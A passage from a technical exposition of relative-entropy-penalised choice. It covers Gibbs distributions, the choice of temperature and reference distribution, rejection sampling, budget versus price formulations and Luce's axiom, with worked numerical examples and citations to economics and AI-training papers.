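If Z is infinite, the penalised objective has no upper limit, so no distribution is best. When the decision maker can choose only options with utility of at most n, the normalising sum Zₙ is finite, so the formula applies and gives a distribution whose objective value is τ log Zₙ. Raising n adds options and Zₙ grows towards Z, so when Z is infinite, τ log Zₙ grows without limit.

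For some references this happens at every temperature. Suppose q is lognormal, with log x standard normal, and again let u(x) = x. The density falls roughly like exp(−(log x)²/2), and (log x)² grows more slowly than any positive multiple of x. So exp(βx) grows faster than the density falls, and Z is infinite for every β > 0, even though average utility under the reference is about 1.65.

A very high temperature does not help. Suppose the decision maker follows q but one time in a million draws from the options worth more than a billion. This adds at least 1,000 to expected utility. The relative entropy is only about 0.0002, so the penalty at τ = 100 is about 0.02.

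Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, prove the general version for financial portfolios. They look for the worst expected value rather than the best, so the sign of the payoff is reversed. If the relevant version of Z is infinite at every temperature, any positive amount of relative entropy is enough to make the expectation arbitrarily extreme, so relative entropy cannot limit it, whatever the temperature.

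The problem is also easy to miss in a simulation. With the lognormal reference and β = 0.01, the weights look harmless until x reaches about 4,500, and options beyond that point have a reference probability of around 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. A million random draws would almost certainly include none of them, and a program that estimated Z from those draws would report a penalised value of about 1.67. It is therefore better to check the tail of q on paper before trusting a numerical answer.

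How light the reference distribution's tail must be depends on how fast utility grows. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) studies a planner who redistributes opportunities, such as job offers, and incurs a relative-entropy penalty for departing from the current distribution. If the planner's payoff grows faster than linearly in x, as x² does, an exponential tail is too heavy for a solution to exist. A solution can also fail to exist when the options are bounded. For example, a payoff of 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero, so the paper gives a reference distribution that stays away from zero as a sufficient condition.

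#### Finite values that no choice attains

In some borderline cases, Z is finite but no optimum exists. Let q(x) be proportional to exp(−x)/(1 + x)² for x ≥ 0, with u(x) = x and τ = 1. The exponentials cancel, so the Gibbs density is 1/(1 + x)², a proper distribution. Z is 2.477, so τ log Z is 0.907. But expected utility and relative entropy are both infinite under this distribution, so the objective is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

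The decision maker can still get as close to 0.907 as they like. Cutting the Gibbs distribution off at x = 9 keeps 90% of its probability and falls short of 0.907 by −log 0.9 = 0.105. The shortfall drops to 0.010 with a cutoff at 99 and to 0.001 with a cutoff at 999. No distribution with finite expected utility and finite relative entropy reaches 0.907 exactly.

Dymetman's theorem on the optimum assumes only that Z is finite, so it fails in this case. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* adds the missing condition that the average of |βu| exp(βu) under q also be finite. In practice, it is enough to check that Z remains finite at a slightly lower temperature.

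Breuer and Csiszár find that a solution can also fail to exist when relative entropy has a fixed limit instead of a penalty. If the power in the last example is 4 instead of 2, the Gibbs distribution at τ = 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 and a relative entropy of 0.146, and Z is infinite at any lower temperature. If the limit on relative entropy is 1, the decision maker can use the remaining 0.854 to add tiny chances of enormous payoffs, gaining almost one unit of utility per unit of relative entropy. Expected utility can approach 0.5 + 0.854 = 1.354 but never reach it.

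#### Why an upper bound on utility is enough

None of these failures can happen if utility has an upper bound M. Every exponential is then at most exp(βM), and so is their average, Z. The extra condition also holds, because |u| exp(βu) stays bounded however negative u becomes. Utility needs no lower bound, since options with very low utility get tiny weights.

Cases where Z is infinite matter even though most real payoffs have an upper limit, because the answer can depend almost entirely on where that limit is set. For the exponential reference with r = 1 and β = 2, removing all options above 100 ensures that an optimum exists, with an average utility of 99 and a penalised value of 50. If the cut-off is 1,000 instead, these become 999 and 500.

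## Choosing the inverse temperature

Given the utilities and the reference distribution, the inverse temperature β is the only number left to choose. Here is the running example at five values of β:

| β | τ | A | B | C | Expected utility | Variance of utility | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.610 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.353 | 0.322 | 0.325 | 1.028 | 0.678 | 0.084 |
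| 1 | 1 | 0.529 | 0.292 | 0.179 | 1.350 | 0.586 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.801 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 1.764 | 0.254 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1.990 | 0.010 | 1.548 |

As β grows, A becomes steadily more likely and C steadily less likely, but B rises a little and then falls. To see why, take the logarithm of the Gibbs formula:

log p(x) = log q(x) + βu(x) − log Z.

Only the last two terms depend on β. The derivative of log Z is Σ q(x)u(x) exp(βu(x)) / Z, which is expected utility under p. So log p(x) changes at the rate u(x) − E_p[u], and multiplying by p(x) gives

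dp(x)/dβ = p(x)( u(x) − E_p[u] ).

As β increases, an option gains probability while its utility is above the current average and loses probability once the average exceeds it. At β = 0 the average is 0.7, so B, with a utility of 1, gains. The average reaches 1 at β = 0.458, where B's probability peaks at 0.322. B returns to its reference probability of 0.3 at β = 0.916, where the penalised value reaches 1. The best option always gains and the worst always loses, but any option in between can rise and then fall as B does if its utility is above the average at β = 0.

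### Diminishing returns

Expected utility is Σ p(x)u(x), so its derivative is

dE_p[u]/dβ = Σ p(x)u(x)( u(x) − E_p[u] ) = E_p[u²] − (E_p[u])² = Var_p(u).

The derivative of expected utility with respect to β is the variance of utility under the decision maker's choice probabilities. This variance is positive unless all options with positive probability under q have the same utility, so raising β increases expected utility except in that case.

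Relative entropy is the average of log(p/q), which equals βu − log Z, so KL(p‖q) = βE_p[u] − log Z. Differentiating gives E_p[u] + βVar_p(u) − E_p[u], and the first and last terms cancel:

dKL/dβ = β·Var_p(u).

Friedrich derives both results. Dividing the first by the second shows how much expected utility a little more relative entropy brings:

dE_p[u]/dKL = 1/β = τ.

This makes sense because τ is the penalty per unit of relative entropy. The decision maker moves away from q until the gain in expected utility per additional unit falls to τ. Moving further requires a larger β, and so a smaller τ, which means each additional unit adds less expected utility than the one before. In the table, the first 0.084 units raise expected utility by 0.328, or 3.9 per unit. Going from β = 2 to β = 5 uses another 0.633 units and adds only 0.226, or 0.36 per unit.

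Raising β does not always bring diminishing gains in expected utility. In the example, the variance rises from 0.610 to 0.678 before it falls, so expected utility rises at an increasing rate until β = 0.458. This happens whenever a few options are much better than average and most are slightly worse. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options and describe average utility as a concave function of β, which is right over most of the range. The curve must steepen slightly at first, however, because their utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, which are skewed in this way.

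The result that expected utility rises with β also holds for large changes. From the identity in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, with p₁ and p₂ the Gibbs distributions at β₁ and β₂,

(β₂ − β₁)( E₂[u] − E₁[u] ) = KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁).

The right-hand side is never negative, so the distribution with the higher β cannot have the lower expected utility.

The penalised value also rises as the temperature falls. Differentiating τ log Z with respect to τ gives log Z − βE_p[u], which is −KL(p‖q). A small rise in τ therefore lowers the penalised value by approximately the rise times the relative entropy. For a rise from τ = 1 to 1.1, this approximation gives a fall of 0.032. The actual fall, from 1.027 to 0.998, is slightly smaller because the decision maker responds by choosing a p with lower relative entropy.

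### The two limits

As β approaches zero, every exponential approaches 1 and p approaches q. The penalised value approaches expected utility under q.

Dividing every weight by exp(βM), where M is the highest utility, gives q(x) exp(−β(M − u(x))). As β grows, the weights of the best options stay at q(x) and all the others shrink to zero, so the choice distribution approaches q restricted to the best options and rescaled to sum to one. If there is only one best option, its probability approaches 1.

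As β increases, the probability of choosing anything other than the best options shrinks exponentially. If the best options have total reference probability Q and lead the next best by Δ, this probability is at most exp(−βΔ)(1 − Q)/Q. In the example, the bound at β = 5 is 0.027, and the actual probability is 0.010.

Ortega and colleagues give a different limit, a uniform distribution over the best options. This is correct only if q gives those options equal probability. Suppose B's utility rises to 2, so that it ties with A. The exponentials of A and B are now equal at every β, so their probabilities keep the ratio 0.2 to 0.3:

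| β | A (utility 2) | B (utility 2) | C (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.528 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.00005 |

As the weight on the penalty falls to zero, the probabilities of A and B approach 0.4 and 0.6. An even split has the same expected utility of 2, but its relative entropy is 0.714 rather than 0.693, so it is worse at any positive weight. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) also notes that the reference breaks ties. At a weight of exactly zero, every split between A and B is optimal, so solving the problem without the penalty would not single out 0.4 and 0.6 as the limit does.

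In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Marc Dymetman (2026) works through a similar case for language models whose answers are either right or wrong. Five possible answers have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are right. As the temperature falls, the optimal probabilities of the right answers approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, keeping the same proportions as in the reference distribution.

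This limit assumes that the decision maker can choose any distribution. Dymetman shows what can happen when it can't, using a small model that generates three-symbol sequences from a three-symbol alphabet. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 are correct. But the model's third symbol can depend only on its second, so the model cannot reproduce the reference restricted to correct sequences. At β = 5 the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 10 it put 97% on one of them. The other six correct sequences, which would together have about 49% in the unrestricted limit, had almost no probability.

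At low temperatures, even a small advantage in expected utility outweighs a large difference in relative entropy. Take two imperfect distributions over Dymetman's five answers. One keeps the right answers in proportion but is wrong 7% of the time. The other puts 88% on a single right answer and is wrong 2% of the time. The first has a relative entropy of 0.441 and the second 1.223. The second scores higher once τ is below 0.064, because its 0.05 advantage in expected utility then exceeds the extra penalty. Before lowering the temperature to approach the ideal limit, it is therefore worth checking that the ideal distribution is available.

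### What a temperature of 1 means

Utility enters the Gibbs formula only through the product βu. If the utilities in the example are in pounds, converting them to pence makes them 200, 100 and 0. Leaving τ at 1 would then make A almost certain, so τ must become 100 to keep the same choice probabilities. Temperature has the same units as utility, so it is high or low only relative to the scale of the utilities.

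The same holds when the decision maker acquires costly information about the world before choosing. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) points out that, for a given prior belief and form of the information cost, behaviour depends only on payoff differences divided by the unit cost.

The log-odds of two options give a concrete way to read τ:

log( p(x)/p(y) ) = log( q(x)/q(y) ) + ( u(x) − u(y) )/τ.

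A utility advantage of τ multiplies the reference odds by e, about 2.7, and an advantage of 0.69τ doubles them. For someone choosing between two jobs, with utility measured in pounds of salary, a temperature of £5,000 means that about £3,500 more in salary doubles the odds of picking the better-paid job. The plausibility of that effect is easier to judge than that of the equivalent β = 0.0002.

Choices cannot separate temperature from the scale of utility, even if the penalised value is also known. This matters when estimating β from data. Ortega and colleagues show that multiplying the temperature and every utility's difference from the penalised value by the same factor leaves both the choice probabilities and the penalised value unchanged. In the example, utilities of 2.973, 0.973 and −1.027 at τ = 2 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0 at τ = 1, and the same penalised value of 1.027.

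Even with the utility scale fixed, the effect of a temperature depends on the reference. Dymetman asks what temperature would make 90% of a model's answers right if a right answer has utility 1 and a wrong one 0. If the reference is right 10% of the time, τ must be 0.23. If it is right half the time, τ must be 0.45, and if it is already right 90% of the time, τ must be infinite. Dymetman advises choosing the target first and calculating the temperature from it, because only the target has a clear meaning.

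This works for any target between the reference average and the highest utility, since expected utility rises steadily with β. For example, an expected utility of 1.5 in the running example requires τ = 0.78. However, one must know the reference average, and may need to estimate it first. A target also doesn't show how much relative entropy it requires, so someone who sets 1.99 instead of 1.76 may not notice that it takes 1.7 times as much.

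### A budget instead of a price

Sometimes the decision maker has a fixed limit B on precision and must maximise E_p[u] subject to KL(p‖q) ≤ B. Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2018) use this formulation in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors*, with B in bits.

The Lagrangian charges τ for each unit of relative entropy above the budget:

E_p[u] − τ( KL(p‖q) − B ).

For any given τ, the term τB is constant, so the maximiser is the same Gibbs distribution as before, but τ must now take the value that makes KL(p‖q) equal to B. Friedrich proves that, with a single best option, relative entropy rises strictly with β from 0 towards −log q(best), so each budget in between has exactly one β. (The derivative of relative entropy with respect to β is β·Var_p(u), which is positive, so Bhandari is incorrect in describing relative entropy as falling when β rises.) A program can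 find β by bisection, raising it when relative entropy is below the budget and lowering it when above.

In the example, a budget of 0.323 gives τ = 1 and the same probabilities as before. A budget of 0.5 gives τ = 0.776 and an expected utility of 1.505. Always choosing A uses 1.609, so a budget above that does not raise expected utility further, and the multiplier is zero.

While the budget binds, the multiplier is the rate at which expected utility rises with the budget. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a limit on information. At B = 0.323, raising the budget by 0.01 adds about 0.01 to expected utility. Someone deciding whether to pay for more time or better equipment could compare this gain with the cost.

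Small budgets have a simple approximation. When β is small, p is close to q and the variance is close to Var_q(u). Integrating the two derivatives from zero gives a gain in expected utility of about β·Var_q(u) and a relative entropy of about β²·Var_q(u)/2. Setting the latter equal to B and eliminating β gives

gain in expected utility ≈ √( 2B·Var_q(u) ).

With B = 0.01 and a variance of 0.61, the formula predicts a gain of 0.110, and the exact gain is 0.112. With B = 0.1, it predicts 0.349, and the exact gain is 0.360. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the budget, so doubling the gain takes about four times the budget. The gain also increases with the variance, so a little deliberation helps most when the options differ widely in utility under the reference.

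### What happens when the stakes rise

The price and the budget give the same family of distributions, so a single set of choice probabilities cannot tell them apart. They make different predictions when payoffs change. Multiply every utility by s. With a fixed price, the effect is the same as multiplying β by s. With a fixed budget, the old probabilities still use exactly B and are still optimal, and only the multiplier changes:

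| Utilities multiplied by | A's probability, price of 1 | Relative entropy, price of 1 | A's probability, budget of 0.323 | Multiplier, budget of 0.323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.353 | 0.084 | 0.529 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.323 | 0.529 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.801 | 0.915 | 0.529 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.548 | 0.529 | 5 |

A fixed penalty per unit of relative entropy is the better model when the scarce resource has other uses. In Costain and Nakov's model of price setting, for example, the resource is staff time, and a firm can put more hours into a decision that matters more. A fixed cap on relative entropy suits a limit that the decision maker cannot change, such as a deadline or the resolution of the eye.

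Both models seem implausible when the stakes are extreme. If each decision had a fixed limit on relative entropy, people would think as hard about a penny as about a million pounds. A fixed penalty per unit of relative entropy would instead make their mistakes almost disappear once the stakes were high enough.

Many real budgets cover more than one decision, which changes the prediction. Suppose a hundred copies of the example share 100 times the budget of 0.323. The best allocation gives every decision the same multiplier, because otherwise moving relative entropy from one decision to another would raise the total expected payoff. If the stakes double in only one decision, it takes a little relative entropy from each of the other 99. The common multiplier rises by just 1%, and A's probability in that decision goes to 0.797, close to the 0.801 predicted with a fixed multiplier. If the stakes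 double in all hundred decisions, the choice probabilities stay the same. A person with a fixed amount of attention for the day can therefore respond to higher stakes in any one choice almost as if the multiplier were fixed.

The experimental evidence does not fit either simple version well. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed capacity using earlier experiments that varied the reward for a correct answer. In one, people saw 100 balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to their chance of winning a cash prize. A fixed capacity implies the same accuracy at every reward, but accuracy rose from 67% to 75%.

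A fixed price does even worse. Given which picture is on the screen, the right guess has utility equal to the reward and the wrong guess has utility zero. With a half-and-half reference, the log-odds of being right should be the reward divided by τ. The last two columns apply this formula to the pooled results:

| Reward (points) | Correct | Relative entropy | Temperature implied (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
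| 5 | 67% | 0.059 | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 0.091 | 45 |
| 70 | 72% | 0.100 | 74 |
| 95 | 75% | 0.131 | 86 |

If the temperature had stayed at 7, accuracy would have passed 99% at a reward of 40. To fit the data, the temperature has to rise about twelvefold as the reward rises nineteenfold. People in this task therefore behaved much more as if their relative entropy were limited to a fixed amount than as if the penalty per unit of it were fixed.

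The figures pool people who may differ a great deal. If half the participants guessed blindly and the other half were always right, the pooled accuracy would be 75% at any reward, whatever the temperature of the second group. But Dean and Neligh, who ran the experiment, reached a similar conclusion in an earlier working paper, *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2017). They report that subjects paid more attention when incentives were higher, though not in the way a cost based on Shannon entropy predicts. They found more support for a wider class of cost functions.

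Accuracy also rose with the reward when people counted balls or picked out the most common shape. Caplin and colleagues found no strong evidence against fixed capacity when people judged the size of an angle. They suggest that extra effort may not help much in that task, so people reach the limit of their perception even when the reward is small. The right model may therefore depend on the task as much as on the person.

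A natural compromise is a penalty that grows faster as relative entropy increases. If the penalty is an increasing, convex function of KL(p‖q), the first-order condition is the same as before with τ replaced by the function's slope at the chosen relative entropy, so the solution is still a Gibbs distribution. A linear penalty keeps τ constant, and a penalty that jumps to infinity at B sets an upper limit on relative entropy. Fitting the ball-counting data would require a penalty between these two, with a slope that rises from 7 to 86 as relative entropy rises from 0.059 to 0.131.

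### Choosing by trial and rejection

So far β has been a ratio in an optimisation problem. Ortega and colleagues also give it a meaning as part of a procedure that needs neither Z nor a list of all the options. The procedure is known as rejection sampling:

1. Draw an option x from the reference distribution.
2. Accept it with probability exp(β(u(x) − M)), where M is the highest utility.
3. If it is rejected, draw again.

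The probability of drawing x and accepting it on any one draw is q(x) exp(β(u(x) − M)). This is the Gibbs weight of x divided by exp(βM), which is the same for every x. Given acceptance, the probability of x is therefore proportional to its Gibbs weight, so the accepted option follows the Gibbs distribution exactly.

In this procedure, β measures how picky the decision maker is. At β = 0, they take the first option that comes up. At β = 1, they always accept A, accept B 37% of the time and C 14%. At β = 2, the figures for B and C fall to 14% and 2%.

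The overall probability of accepting a draw is Z/exp(βM), and the expected number of draws is the reciprocal of this probability. In the example, the expected number is 2.6 at β = 1, 4.0 at β = 2 and 4.9 at β = 5. It never exceeds 5, because A turns up once in five draws on average and is always accepted. Because the actual number varies, the decision maker must allow for 10 draws at β = 1 and 17 at β = 2 to be 99% sure of finishing.

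The search effort depends on how often good options come up, not on how many options there are. If we split C into fifty options with utility 0 and reference probability 0.01 each, the expected number of draws at β = 1 is still 2.6. Ortega and colleagues make this point for much larger sets, where examining every option would be impractical. But the point holds only if the distribution of utility under q stays the same. Adding fifty bad options and spreading a uniform reference over the longer list makes good options rarer and the search longer.

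The procedure also requires M or an upper bound on it. An overestimate gives the same distribution but takes more draws. At β = 1, using 3 instead of 2 raises the expected number of draws from 2.6 to 7.2. An underestimate gives the wrong distribution. With a target of 1, the decision maker always accepts both A and B, and the probabilities become 0.292, 0.439 and 0.269.

Relative entropy measures only part of the search effort. The logarithm of the expected number of draws equals KL(p‖q) + β(M − E_p[u]), which at β = 1 is 0.323 + 0.650. The second term comes from the draws that the decision maker rejects.

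Rejection sampling would be inefficient if effort were measured in draws. Accepting the first A or B that comes up takes 2 draws on average and yields an expected utility of 1.4, while rejection sampling at β = 1 takes 2.6 draws and yields only 1.35. The simpler rule looks worse only when the penalty is relative entropy, because ruling out C completely uses 0.693 units, compared with 0.323 for rejection sampling. A searcher could therefore produce Gibbs choices without calculating them, but this doesn't show that a searcher who wanted to save effort would do so.

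Hihn and colleagues use the draws differently. Their decision maker starts from one draw and repeatedly considers a nearby alternative, always accepting a better one and sometimes accepting a worse one, and stops after a set number of steps. In their simulations, more steps led to higher expected utility. A decision maker who stops early will generally not have reached a Gibbs distribution, so Hihn and colleagues treat the Gibbs solution as a benchmark for how efficiently the steps were used. In that setting it is natural to fix the number of steps rather than β, which describes the result only approximately.

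## Choosing the reference distribution

The Gibbs formula holds for any reference distribution, so a modeller has to find q somewhere outside the mathematics. The log-odds formula that helped to interpret the temperature also shows what depends on q. Dividing the Gibbs formula for option i by the one for option j cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = log(qᵢ/qⱼ) + β(uᵢ − uⱼ).

The reference adds a constant to the log-odds, and utility adds a term proportional to β. For A against C, the constant is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 and the utility term is 2β, so C is more likely than A until β reaches 0.458. At β = 1 the log-odds are 1.084, and A is almost three times as likely as C.

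An error in the reference odds qᵢ/qⱼ therefore makes the predicted odds wrong by the same factor at every temperature. If a modeller overstates qᵢ/qⱼ by a factor of two, the predicted odds are also too high by a factor of two.

### A reference weight as a utility bonus

Since q equals exp(β · τ log q), the weight q exp(βu) equals exp(β(u + τ log q)). The decision maker therefore chooses as if by the logit rule, with a bonus of τ log q added to each option's utility. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* uses this form for people who give up some utility to get information before they choose. At τ = 1 the bonuses for A, B and C are −1.609, −1.204 and −0.693. They are all negative because no probability exceeds one, but only the differences between them affect the choice probabilities, and C's bonus is 0.916 higher than A's.

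The bonus is proportional to the temperature, so it is not a fixed part of utility. Using the bonuses from τ = 1 at other temperatures is the same mistake as dividing log q by the temperature.

Overcoming strong reference odds takes a large utility advantage. If the reference favours one option over another by 999 to 1, the other needs an advantage of τ log 999, or about 6.9τ, to become equally likely. The same issue arises in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this training raises the better response's log-odds relative to the reference, but does not necessarily make it the more likely response. If the reference favours the worse response by 999 to 1 and the better one has a utility advantage of 2τ, the optimal model still favours the worse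 response by about 135 to 1.

### How sensitive the probabilities are

Multiplying all the reference weights by the same number changes Z but not p, so each weight can vary on its own without the others adjusting to keep the sum at one. The derivative of log Z with respect to log qⱼ is qⱼ exp(βuⱼ)/Z, which is pⱼ. Hence

∂log pᵢ/∂log qⱼ = 1{i=j} − pⱼ,

where 1{i=j} is one if i and j are the same option and zero otherwise. At β = 1, raising A's weight by 10% should raise its probability by about 4.7% and lower the other two by about 5.3% each. The exact changes are 4.5% and 5.0%. A rare option's probability moves almost one for one with its own weight, while that of a nearly certain option hardly moves.

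Replacing the reference in the example with a uniform one gives these probabilities:

| β | A, B, C with q = 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | A, B, C with uniform q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.353, 0.322, 0.325 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.529, 0.292, 0.179 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.801, 0.163, 0.037 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.990, 0.010, 0.0001 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 |

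By β = 5, the probability of A and the expected utility are nearly the same under both references, but C is still about 2.5 times as likely under the original one. Someone who studies rare, serious mistakes therefore needs a good reference even when the temperature is low.

### Zeros and very small weights

An option with zero reference probability stays at zero at every positive temperature, but one with a tiny positive reference probability can become likely as the temperature falls. If we add an option D to the example, with utility 3 and a reference probability of one in a million, its probability is about 7 in a million at τ = 1. It equals A's probability at τ = 0.082 and reaches 94% at τ = 0.067.

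At any fixed temperature, p(D) shrinks smoothly to zero as q(D) does, so the distinction matters only if the temperature may be very low or D's utility very high. It also matters less when someone searches for options. Ortega and colleagues treat the reference as the source of proposals, so a searcher never inspects an option outside it. With a weight of one in a million, rejection sampling at τ = 0.067 would take nearly a million draws on average, and most searchers would stop long before that.

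*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the same limit in AI training, where a relative-entropy penalty lets training reweight responses that have positive probability under the base model but not add responses that have zero probability. Language models usually give every response some probability, so in practice the more common obstacle is that a good response never appears in the training samples.

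A reference weight of exactly zero is best kept for options that the decision maker cannot take. No finite amount of data can establish that an option's weight is zero, though a single observed choice of that option would refute it.

### Luce's axiom

Luce's axiom, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two options to be the same whatever other options are available. Testing the Gibbs formula against this axiom requires a reference distribution for each menu, or set of available options. The formula satisfies the axiom if the temperature, the options' utilities and the ratio of any two options' reference weights are the same in every menu where they appear.

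Removing C from the example and rescaling the other two weights gives a reference of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. At τ = 1 their probabilities become 0.644 and 0.356, so the odds of A to B are still 1.8 to 1. A uniform reference on each menu also satisfies the axiom, because the ratio of any two weights is always one.

The result depends on τ staying fixed when C is removed. Suppose instead that relative entropy is capped at 0.323. Once C is removed, keeping the old odds between A and B would give a relative entropy of only 0.121. The decision maker can therefore shift more probability to A until relative entropy reaches the cap. This raises the odds of A over B from 1.8 to 3.8, so the axiom fails even though the relative weights of A and B are unchanged.

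The axiom does not require people to make mistakes. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) allows for options that are never chosen and proves that a rule satisfies the axiom exactly when it keeps only the best available options under some fixed ranking and divides the probability among them in fixed proportions. The Gibbs distribution has this form in the limit of zero temperature, with utility as the ranking and the reference weights as the proportions.

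What counts as an option also matters. If C gave a utility of 2 and A gave 0, the odds of getting the better outcome at τ = 1 would be 18 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, because the weight of 0.5 belongs to C, not to its outcome. Matějka and McKay therefore replace Luce's axiom with two weaker ones. The first is that the odds between two actions must not change when only the outcomes of other actions change. The second is that when two actions lead to the same outcome, the odds between them must not depend on what that outcome is. If people choose at least three of the actions with positive probability, these two conditions hold exactly when the choice probabilities fit the formula for some set of weights and utilities.

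### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960 with an example that is now usually told about buses. A commuter likes the bus and the train equally, and under a uniform reference takes each with probability 1/2. The company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. All three options have equal utility, so a uniform reference gives each probability 1/3, and the probability of taking the train falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

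Splitting the bus's reference weight between the two buses avoids this. With 1/4 for each bus and 1/2 for the train, the train keeps its probability of 1/2. This also works when the utilities differ. If the train's utility is higher by τ, its probability is 0.731 with one bus. Adding a second bus lowers it to 0.576 under a uniform reference, but leaves it at 0.731 if the two buses split the original bus's weight.

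The repair gives up Luce's axiom, however, since the odds of the red bus against the train fall from 1 to 1/2 when the blue bus arrives. Keeping the weights at 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 for every menu would restore the axiom, but then withdrawing the blue bus would raise the train's probability to 2/3. No fixed set of positive weights can leave the train at 1/2 in both cases. The reference has to depend on the menu. (Matějka and McKay prove that a decision maker who also optimises the reference treats duplicates as a single option.)

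Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, points out that 1/3 could be the right answer if the extra bus shortened the wait or added seats. By the log-odds form, that benefit would have to be worth τ log 2, or about 0.69τ, because raising the utility of going by bus by this amount moves the odds of bus against train from 1 to 2. A modeller who wants to account for a shorter wait would do better to estimate its value than to let the number of buses set it.

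The uniform distribution depends on how the options are listed. Listing "bus" once gives a different distribution from listing each bus separately, and physical descriptions don't always show which list is right. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, argue that whether two options are duplicates depends on the person's choices rather than on the objects. A red bus and a blue bus are different options for a commuter who cares about colour. If the commuter doesn't care, swapping one bus for the other leaves the probabilities of choosing the other options unchanged, which an observer can check.

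Their own rule has the person first pick an attribute, such as travelling by bus, and then pick an option that has it. The rule also covers partial duplicates. Suppose one airline flies to two destinations, two rivals each fly to a different one of them, and a traveller likes the destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline. The traveller chooses the first airline with probability 3/4 against either rival alone and 1/2 against both together. Any rule that satisfied Luce's axiom and gave the same 3/4 against each rival alone would give 3/5 against both.

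Near-duplicates are harder to handle than exact copies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) deals with identical AI responses by pooling their data before training, but its guarantee does not cover responses that differ by even one synonym.

### Merging options without changing the answer

Splitting and merging are safe if the weights add up and the merged option has the right utility. Let G be a group of options with total reference probability q(G), and define

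V(G) = τ log Σ ( q(x)/q(G) ) exp(βu(x)),

where the sum runs over the options in G. This is the group's own soft maximum, the penalised value of a decision maker who must choose from G and has q rescaled to G as a reference. Multiplying out gives

q(G) exp(βV(G)) = Σ q(x) exp(βu(x)),

so the group contributes exactly as much to Z as its members did. Ortega and colleagues use this to show that a decision problem can have a coarser or finer description with the same Z. The decision maker can choose a group first and then an option within it, applying the Gibbs formula both times, and end up with the original probabilities.

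In the example at τ = 1, merging B and C gives a group with weight 0.8 and utility log(1.315/0.8) = 0.497. Z is still 2.793 and A still has a probability of 0.529. Other ways of assigning a utility to the group give a different answer:

| Utility assigned to the group of B and C | Value | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Soft maximum | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Average under the reference | 0.375 | 0.559 |
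| Average under the Gibbs distribution | 0.620 | 0.498 |
| Utility of the best member | 1.000 | 0.405 |

The group's utility depends on the temperature (it is 0.611 at τ = 0.5), so a modeller who merges options has to recalculate it whenever τ changes. If all the members have the same utility, as the two buses do, the group's soft maximum equals that utility at any temperature, and only the total weight matters.

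### Where the weights could come from

A uniform reference suits someone who cannot tell the options apart before looking into them. Matějka and McKay prove that if the decision maker's prior belief treats the options as interchangeable, choices follow the ordinary logit rule. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) notes that a uniform reference is much harder to defend when there are very many options. Under a uniform reference over ten-letter strings, one sensible word would need a utility advantage of 32.6τ to be as likely as all the other strings combined.

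Past behaviour can serve as the reference distribution because it already concentrates on sensible options and data on it is often available. Hihn and colleagues train a neural network on a decision maker's earlier choices and use it to propose the starting point for the next search. In AI training, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a uniform reference as encouraging exploration and a pretrained model as preserving what the system already does.

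Using past behaviour as the reference distribution risks counting utility twice. Suppose someone has always chosen A, B and C with the logit probabilities at τ = 1, which are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A modeller who takes these as q and applies the same utilities again predicts 0.867 for A, although nothing about the person has changed. Repeating the step raises this probability further. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), each round of training uses the previous round's solution as its reference. After m rounds the weights are q exp(mβu), the same as after one round at temperature τ/m. An engineer may want this effect, but as a model of habit it implies that everyone ends up choosing the best option with near certainty.

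Defaults and salience connect more directly to the definition of q, which describes choice when the penalty for deviating is prohibitively large. *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2022) models choice under a deadline, with a temperature that falls as people get more time. Its bias term, which corresponds to log q, reflects memory and whatever is immediately visible. A shopper with no time goes by habit, or by price and brand, while one with more time also reads the label for origin and nutrition. As the available time approaches zero, the bias alone determines the choice probabilities. Very fast choices should therefore come close to revealing q, provided that people in a hurry use the same process as people with more time.

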